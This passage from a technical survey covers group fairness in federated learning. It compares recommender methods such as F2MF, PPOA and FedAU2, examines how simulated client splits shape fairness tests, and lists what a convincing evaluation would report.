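Kaur and colleagues conclude that the larger group always gets better predictions, but their figures for age in ML-100K show the reverse. Their experiments also conflict with those of Liu and colleagues on whether federation helps. They found a clearly larger gap in the federated recommender than in ordinary matrix factorisation, and attributed it to the averaging. The two teams used different losses and compared against different central models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

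When the server held labelled data amounting to 20% of the total, RS-FairFRS reduced the gap by about 40% and had the lowest overall error of the federated versions. It worked less well when the server had all the data, which the paper attributes to outliers without testing this separately. The gap shrank even with only a quarter of each labelled user's ratings.

Twenty per cent is still a lot of labelled data, but it includes few members of a small group. ML-100K has 54 users under 18, so a random fifth contains about eleven of them. Their preferences will define fairness for the rest of the group. The labelled people must also resemble the current users. If the old dataset came from a service whose female members were mostly students, $V_{\text{fair}}$ would suit female students.

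The penalty as printed has another weakness. It is the disadvantaged group's error minus the advantaged group's error, so minimising it keeps rewarding a larger error for the advantaged group even after the two errors are equal. Taking the absolute value or the square of the difference would fix this.

### Separate averages for women and men

Ding and colleagues object to the scaling rule because slowing men's learning so that women catch up makes men's recommendations worse and doesn't address what they see as the main cause of the gap. They argue that when the server averages everyone's item vectors, the larger group's tastes outweigh the smaller group's. Their method, PPOA, computes a separate average for each gender without revealing users' genders to the server.

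The trick is to spread each number over two dimensions, so that the groups' contributions don't mix. Choose two vectors at right angles, such as $(1,2)$ for men and $(-2,1)$ for women. Each phone multiplies every number in its item vectors by its owner's vector and sends the resulting pair. Suppose two men have the values 3 and 5 for some entry, and one woman has 10:

| | Value | Pair sent |
|---|---|---|
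| First man | 3 | $(3,6)$ |
| Second man | 5 | $(5,10)$ |
| Woman | 10 | $(-20,10)$ |
| Sum | | $(-12,26)$ |

The server returns the sum to everyone. A man's phone takes its dot product with $(1,2)$, which is $-12+52=40$. Dividing by 5, the squared length of the vector, gives 8, the men's total. The woman's phone computes $24+26=50$ and divides by 5 to get 10, the women's total. The phones also send their vectors alone, and the same calculation on the sum of those vectors gives the number of men and women, 2 and 1. Each phone can then work out its own group's average, which is 4 for men and 10 for women.

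Secure aggregation hides the pairs with masks that a trusted third party creates. Without the masks, anyone could see which direction a pair points in, and so the user's gender. With the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the method amounts to giving each gender its own slot and having every phone fill the other slot with zeros. The server still learns the two averages and the two counts, so the only woman in a round has no protection. Sending two numbers for each original one doubles the traffic. Ding and colleagues offset this by rounding 32-bit numbers to 16 bits, with no visible loss of accuracy.

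They compared PPOA with plain federated matrix factorisation (FedMF) and F2MF with $\lambda=0.5$ on both MovieLens datasets and on Foursquare data about visits to places in New York. They held back one item per user and checked whether it appeared in the user's top ten recommendations (the hit rate) and how high it ranked (NDCG). The table shows the gap between women and men on each measure.

| | ML-100K: hit rate | NDCG | ML-1M: hit rate | NDCG | Foursquare: hit rate | NDCG |
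|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMF | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.056 | 0.021 |
| F2MF | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| PPOA | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

On ML-1M and Foursquare, PPOA left the smallest gaps between groups. On ML-100K it widened them, but both groups did better, with NDCG rising from 0.207 to 0.224 for women and from 0.206 to 0.219 for men. When Ding and colleagues swapped the women's and men's item vectors on that dataset, NDCG fell by 29%, so the two sets encoded different information.

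With separate averages, each group learns only from its own members. Women are 273 of the 943 users in ML-100K, and a film that few of them have rated gets a poor vector in the women's model even if hundreds of men have rated it. Ding and colleagues suggest mixing a fraction of the other group's average into each group's vectors, but they don't test this. Mixing seems necessary for groups smaller than a gender group, such as the under-18s.

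### Removing the attribute from the user's vector

A user vector can reveal gender or age, as can the viewing history it is learned from. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *FedAU2*, tested this with an attacker who sees the user vectors and knows the attributes of 20% of the users. The attacker trains a small classifier on those users and applies it to the rest. On ML-1M, the classifier guessed gender with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for women and men) of 70% to 72%, where chance gives 50%. F²PGNN uploads user vectors to the server, so it is open to this attack regardless of the noise it adds to the group totals.

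One remedy is adversarial training on the phone. A small network predicts the owner's gender from the user vector, and the phone changes the vector to make the prediction fail. The gender label never leaves the phone, but the phones train the network together by sending its updates to the server, and these updates depend on the label. A server can recover the gender with up to 90% accuracy by searching for the label most consistent with an update. FedAU2 multiplies the network's internal values by random numbers, which cuts this accuracy to 58%. It also trains against the network only when the prediction is right, since a network that can't predict gender gives no useful signal. This keeps training stable without a preparatory phase.

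The table compares FedAU2 on ML-1M with a method that adds differential-privacy noise to the whole model, for two types of federated recommender.

| | FedNCF: attacker's accuracy | NDCG | FedVAE: attacker's accuracy | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 70.3% | 0.390 | 72.0% | 0.417 |
| Noise | 61.8% | 0.308 | 66.7% | 0.301 |
| FedAU2 | 51.4% | 0.352 | 55.4% | 0.399 |

Averaged across all datasets and models, NDCG fell by 20% with noise and by 4.5% with FedAU2. General noise distorts everything in a vector, including the user preferences that recommendations depend on, while FedAU2's adversary mainly removes information that predicts the attribute.

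Among federated methods, FedAU2 comes closest to making recommendations that don't depend on the sensitive attribute. It does not measure whether women and men get equally good recommendations, and it balanced the numbers of women and men in the data beforehand, which removes one of the usual causes of a gap. Removing gender information from the vectors could widen a quality gap if one group's tastes are more closely tied to gender, because that group would lose more useful information.

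### Who gains when the gap closes

F2MF can close a gap by improving the worse-off group's recommendations or by worsening the better-off group's. In matrix factorisation, a user's private vector learns only from that user's ratings, so halving its gradient slows its training without changing the value it converges to for given item vectors. If training stops early, the better-off group's user vectors are left less trained. The item vectors do converge to different values, because the multipliers change each group's weight in the average. In ML-1M, $\lambda=0.5$ raises women's share of the weight from 28% to 54%. This shift helps women as long as the model is too small to serve both groups' tastes.

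Ding and colleagues found that F2MF slowed men's learning on both MovieLens datasets. Sim and Park (2026), in *Low-pass Personalized Subgraph Federated Recommendation*, found a similar pattern for popularity. They sorted the Amazon-Book data into a tail, a middle and a head by number of interactions. They describe these as groups of users but discuss them as unpopular and popular items. The table gives NDCG for lists of 20, including results for their method, LPSFed, with and without its popularity correction.

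| | Tail | Middle | Head | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.0017 | 0.0077 | 0.0570 | 0.0264 |
| F2MF | 0.0037 | 0.0112 | 0.0438 | 0.0225 |
| LPSFed without correction | 0.0031 | 0.0113 | 0.0610 | 0.0301 |
| LPSFed | 0.0063 | 0.0143 | 0.0752 | 0.0390 |

F2MF more than doubled the tail's score, but this was a gain of 0.002, while the head's score fell by 0.013 and overall quality fell by 15%. LPSFed improved the head, the tail and overall quality. The absolute gap between head and tail is larger under LPSFed than under FedAvg, so ranking the systems by that gap alone would put LPSFed last despite its better results.

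The methods compare as follows on what they need and whom they help:

| | Group labels | More than two groups | Effect on the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (F2MF) | Every phone reports its own, with noise | Formula exists; control was weak for five age bands | Slows the better-off group, speeds up the other |
| Agrawal and colleagues (F²PGNN) | As F2MF | Formula only; tests use two | Only the average error and the gap reported |
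| Kaur and colleagues (RS-FairFRS) | Only for the labelled people at the server | Penalty compares two | Average error fell; the printed penalty can push the better-off group down |
| Ding and colleagues (PPOA) | Every phone uses its own, under masks | Any number in theory; traffic grows with each | Improved both on ML-100K |

F2MF's multipliers can be set to avoid levelling down. Phones in the better-off group could keep a multiplier of 1 while those in the worse-off group use $1+\lambda$. The better-off group would still lose some influence over the item vectors, but its members' private vectors would train at the full learning rate. Nobody seems to have compared this version with the original.

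### Popular items and their providers

Federated work on the item side concerns popularity bias, the tendency to recommend what is already popular, rather than fair shares of attention for groups of providers. *FedeRank* (2020) let users choose what fraction of their feedback to send and tracked how often each item received updates and how often it reached a top-ten list. When users sent a tenth of their feedback, the updates already carried information about item popularity, but the popularity of items in the final lists did not change in the way expected from the updates. The paper measured these effects but did not correct them.

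LPSFed does correct for popularity. Its clients are large pieces of a shop's data, such as one country's customers and purchases, rather than phones. Each client trains the recommender alongside a second model that predicts purchases only from how active each user is and how popular each item is. The recommender gets little extra credit for predicting purchases that popularity alone would have predicted. For other purchases, the training loss requires a more confident prediction, by a margin that grows as popularity becomes a worse predictor of the purchase. Each client shares the parameters of two small networks and its average margin. The server averages these, and each client blends the averages with its own values, giving its own more weight if its purchase pattern is unusual. Adding the margin doubled the tail's score in the table above, from 0.0031 to 0.0063.

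Better predictions for niche items do not guarantee exposure for the people who make them. A federated system that gives small record labels or minority sellers a set share of exposure appears to be missing from the literature, but it could be built from existing methods. Suppose songs from small labels make up 30% of what listeners choose but get 20% of the exposure. The server could publish a bonus of 0.1 points for those songs. Each phone adds the bonus to its predicted ratings before sorting, then sends a masked report of how much exposure each group of songs received. The server raises or lowers the bonus until the share reaches 30%. This needs no retraining and no information about listeners, and a small bonus mainly swaps songs whose predicted ratings were close. However, if one group of listeners strongly prefers the large labels, its recommendations worsen more, so the server would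 also have to track the gap between listener groups.

### Newer work and language models

Many federated recommenders labeled "fair" address something other than fairness between user groups. *Personalized Recommendation Models in Federated Settings* (2025), a survey, lists three fairness methods, Cali3F, CF-FedSR and FPFR. Kaur and colleagues describe Cali3F as aiming for a uniform NDCG across clients, which is client fairness. *Fairness-aware federated recommender design* (2026) selects phones for each round by how much data they hold, how much privacy noise would distort their updates and how often they have already taken part. It reports fairness gains of 10% to 39% on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix, but these gains concern which phones get to train the model. Choosing phones evenly could help a group whose phones the server tends to skip, though it need not make recommendations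 fair across groups. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FairFRL*, extend fairness-aware federated training to recommendation across several domains, using sequences of users' choices as data.

Recommenders built on language models have their own fairness problems. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) tested a centralised one on ML-1M, both with and without the user's gender in the prompt. A model tuned for accuracy scored badly on gender fairness, and reducing the unfairness coincided with better recommendations on that dataset. Mi and colleagues list four federated recommenders built on language models, in which clients share only a small set of tuned parameters, but they do not include equal treatment of user groups among the purposes of these systems.

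F2MF's multiplier would work unchanged on such parameters, because it needs only a loss for each user and a gradient to scale. The privacy problem and the question of who gains would also carry over. A language model also brings associations from its original training text. Scaling the updates speeds up learning for the group that is behind, but it can't target those associations directly, and a phone with a few dozen ratings has little data to correct them.

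## Testing fairness methods with realistic differences between clients

Most tests of fair federated learning use simulated federations. Researchers take a dataset collected in one place, divide the records among simulated clients and train on the pieces. How they divide the records determines how the clients differ, and so which fairness problems can show up in the test.

### Splitting by group and label

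The usual tool is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of shares that add up to 1. Ezzeldin and colleagues drew one list per group to decide how much of that group each client receives. In *FAIR-FATE* (2022), a later training method, the lists cover every combination of group $s$ and label $y$. With $K$ clients,

$$(p_{s,y,1},\dots,p_{s,y,K})\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\sigma,\dots,\sigma),$$

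and client $k$ receives the share $p_{s,y,k}$ of the records with that group and label. The parameter $\sigma$ controls how uneven the shares are. With ten clients, each share averages 10%. Its standard deviation is 12 percentage points at $\sigma=0.5$ and 3 points at $\sigma=10$.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men go to three clients, and the label says whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. One possible set of draws gives these counts:

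| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women above | 210 | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| Women below | 70 | 420 | 210 | 700 |
| Men above | 100 | 100 | 300 | 500 |
| Men below | 250 | 200 | 50 | 500 |
| Share of women above | 75% | 7% | 22% | 30% |
| Share of men above | 29% | 33% | 86% | 50% |

Men are ahead in the whole population, but women are far ahead at client 1. A single parameter has changed the mix of groups, the local income levels and the direction of the gap. Real datasets split this way are also uneven. In Salazar and colleagues' example with the COMPAS data, ten clients and $\sigma=0.5$, one client holds about 40% of the white defendants who did not reoffend and another holds about 10%.

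Some researchers choose by hand what share of each group each client receives. In one test in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* (2021), three clients received 50%, 30% and 20% of one group and 20%, 40% and 40% of the other. Fixed shares are easier to reproduce than random draws, but they cover only one way of dividing the data.

### Splits that work for a numeric target

Splitting by group and label has no direct meaning for wages, because almost everyone has a different wage and so a different label. If a researcher drew a separate list of shares for each wage, each list would typically assign only one person. Averaged over the draws, that person is equally likely to land at any client, so the split is completely random whatever $\sigma$ is.

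*FedAIoT* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built on data from sensors and other connected devices, includes a regression task that predicts a home's energy use. To apply the Dirichlet split, which needs labels, they sorted the readings by energy use into ten bins of roughly equal size, treated the bins as labels and divided the data across 80 clients. All the readings come from a single home over four and a half months, so the clients don't correspond to anything real, and the task has no sensitive groups.

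Groups can be included by drawing the shares for each combination of group and bin. The number of bins matters as much as $\sigma$. With ten clients and $\sigma=0.5$, a client's average rank in a group's wage distribution typically differs from the group's average by about 10 percentage points if there are 10 bins, but only by 3 or 4 points if there are 100. Readers therefore need both $\sigma$ and the number of bins to know how different a paper's clients are.

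Researchers can also split data between clients by features instead of the target. In *Federated Dataset Simulation*, Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026) used a pretrained model to turn each image into a list of numbers, grouped similar images into clusters and gave each client one cluster. On a set of small photographs with ten clients, this made the clients' labels differ slightly more than a strong Dirichlet split did, even though the method didn't use the labels. The images differed far more, scoring 146 on a standard distance between image sets, compared with 39 for the Dirichlet split. They measured that distance with a separate model, since the model that made the clusters would exaggerate it. They also note that splitting by a feature unrelated to the target has little effect on training. The tests used only images, but the same procedure on wage data would produce clients that resemble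 industries or regions.

**Natural partitions** use a division that already exists in the data. American census records include each person's state, and *FedCF* (2025), a method for expressing the uncertainty of predictions fairly, was tested on six ways of dividing these records, including one client per state or territory. *Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2026) used 10, 25 or 50 states as clients, then smaller census areas for 100 and 250 clients. Film ratings divide naturally into one client per user. These partitions work unchanged for numeric targets, but the researcher can't control how much the clients differ.

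Each kind of split leaves something the same at every client, apart from chance:

| Clients receive shares of | Works for wages? | Same at every client |
|---|---|---|
| Each group | Yes | The distribution of features and outcomes within a group |
| Each group and label | No | The features of people with the same group and label |
| Each group and quantile bin | Yes | The features and outcomes of people in the same group and bin |
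| Each cluster of similar records | Yes | The relation between the clustered features and the outcome |
| Natural units, such as states | Yes | Nothing guaranteed |

In the top row, clients differ only in how many women and men they hold, so any given model has the same gap between women and men at every client as in the whole population. Such a test can show that uneven group sizes disturb training, but it can't distinguish local from global fairness. A split by features that include experience also can't produce two firms that pay differently for the same experience. Creating that difference requires a natural partition or a deliberate change to the outcomes.

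### What researchers have tested on

Of the 48 works in the survey by Salazar and colleagues, about two thirds use Adult, a quarter use COMPAS, 17% use CelebA and only two use ML-1M. The works usually turn datasets that could support regression into binary classification tasks. The three that use the newer census income data predict whether income exceeds 50,000 dollars, and the two that use law school data predict who passes the bar exam.

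Research outside federated learning favors binary targets just as strongly. The benchmark in *Where to Intervene?* (2026) treats every dataset as binary classification, on the grounds that most fairness definitions and corrections exist for that case. Federated learning studies also rarely test with realistic clients. *Fairness in Federated Learning* reviewed 121 papers on all kinds of fairness and found that fewer than 10% tested on data from the field their methods were meant for. Only one paper on group fairness was motivated by a real federated problem and also tested its method on real federated data.

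Several public datasets keep a numeric target, and each has gaps:

| Dataset | Numeric target | Possible clients | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Dollars per year | States or smaller areas | Employers or banks as clients; exact values for the highest incomes, which the Census Bureau masks |
| Communities and Crime | Crime rate | States | Individual people; enough records, with about 40 communities per state |
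| Law school | Grades | None that match real schools | Named schools; much of a gap to correct |
| eICU | Length of stay | Hospitals | Patients outside intensive care |
| MovieLens | Film rating | Users | Information about users' devices |

eICU, a collection of intensive-care records from American hospitals, deserves more attention than it gets. Its clients are real institutions, and the records contain admission and discharge times. Three of the 48 works use it, for what Salazar and colleagues list as "different medical outcomes". Nobody appears to have published a test of group fairness on it with length of stay as the target.

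### When clients want different kinds of fairness

Most simulations assume that every client has the same fairness problem, but Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025), in *Benefits of the Federation?*, gave clients different ones. They took census data from 20 states, with up to 20,000 training records each, and predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. They deleted records so that 10 states had a large gap between women and men and the other 10 had a large gap between married and unmarried people. They ran three federated methods, each aimed at one of the two attributes. The methods were FedMinMax (adapted to demographic parity), a fairness penalty at each client, and local reweighting of the records. They compared the results with models that each state trained alone, with and without a fairness correction.

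When a state joined a federation that corrected for the wrong attribute, its fairness gap was often larger than with its own uncorrected model. For most states, training a fair model alone reduced the gap more than joining a fair federation did. More states gained accuracy than fairness by joining. The results are in plots and many of the differences are small, so the ranking of individual states is less certain than the overall pattern.

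Correcting for marital status generally reduced gaps more than correcting for sex, even in states where the main gap was by sex. Corbucci and colleagues suspect this is because those states also started with a sizeable marital gap, but they didn't test it. When they grouped states by fairness aim and trained one model per group, both gaps shrank with a small loss of accuracy. In a second task, predicting employment, grouping helped the sex group but not the marital-status group. Grouping also requires states to reveal which gaps they have.

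*FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of set-up into a benchmark of twelve datasets built from American and Dutch census data and CelebA. In half of them, clients have fairness gaps on different attributes. In the rest, the gaps are on the same attribute but affect different groups, such as Black people at one client and Asian people at another. The software reports fairness for each client, attribute and group.

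One version used the 50 states and Puerto Rico as clients. The gap by sex was larger than the gap by race at 22 of them, and the gap by race was larger at the other 29. Plain FedAvg widened the gaps at most clients compared with models trained locally. The fairness penalty and the reweighting, both aimed at sex, reduced the sex gap at every client but increased the race gap at most of them. In the version where the worst-off racial group differed between clients, federated training increased the number of clients where the smallest groups were worst off.

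That last finding needs some caution, because gaps for tiny groups are mostly noise. When Heilmann and colleagues divided Wyoming into five clients, the gap by race in the recorded outcomes reached the maximum of 1.00 at two of them, while the gap by sex stayed between 0.21 and 0.27. A gap of 1.00 means that everyone in one racial group had the high income and nobody in another did, which probably reflects only a few people.

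*FedFACT* avoids the problem by testing with only 2 clients for COMPAS and 5 for the other datasets, so that each client has enough people for a local measurement. This makes the local figures more reliable, but the tests provide little evidence about federations of 50 hospitals.

All of these experiments use binary labels, and the benchmark's method of creating unfairness requires them. Heilmann and colleagues delete or relabel records with a negative label in a chosen group, but a wage has no negative label. A numeric version could lower women's recorded wages by 10% at half of the firms, or delete the records of the best-paid women at those firms. Lowering the wages imitates biased records, so the tester should measure errors against both the original and the altered wages. Deleting records imitates selective hiring or record-keeping.

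Salazar and colleagues describe a study of health records from real hospitals whose results agree with the simulations. In both of the datasets studied, adapting the federated model to each hospital tended to improve fairness at the more biased hospitals but could worsen it at the less biased ones. Averages over clients hide such differences. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, stress that models with nearly equal accuracy can differ in fairness, so the result of a comparison based on one training run per method may be due to chance.

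### What a convincing test would report

For regression, a reader should be able to find:

- Errors and gaps in the target's own units, next to those of a model that predicts the average for everyone. A useless model can easily look fair.
- Each group's average error and average signed error, before and after the correction, along with the Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions.
- The global gap, the gap at every client and the number of people behind each one.
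- The splitting procedure in full, including the number of bins, and a measurement of how different the resulting clients are. One split should be natural, and one should make the local and global gaps disagree.
- Results for plain federated averaging, for training on pooled data and for a fair model that each client trains alone.
- The spread over several random splits and several training runs.

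For recommendation, the list changes because each client is usually one person:

- Each user group's average NDCG or recall before and after the correction, to show whether either group lost quality.
- The number of users in each group, with at least one group much smaller than women in MovieLens.
- A comparison with a centralised recommender that uses the same loss, and with a list of the most popular items.
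- A run in which slow phones drop out, and in which one group owns more of them.
- The exposure of items from small providers before and after the correction.
- How the system learns which group a user belongs to, and the results with the privacy noise switched on.
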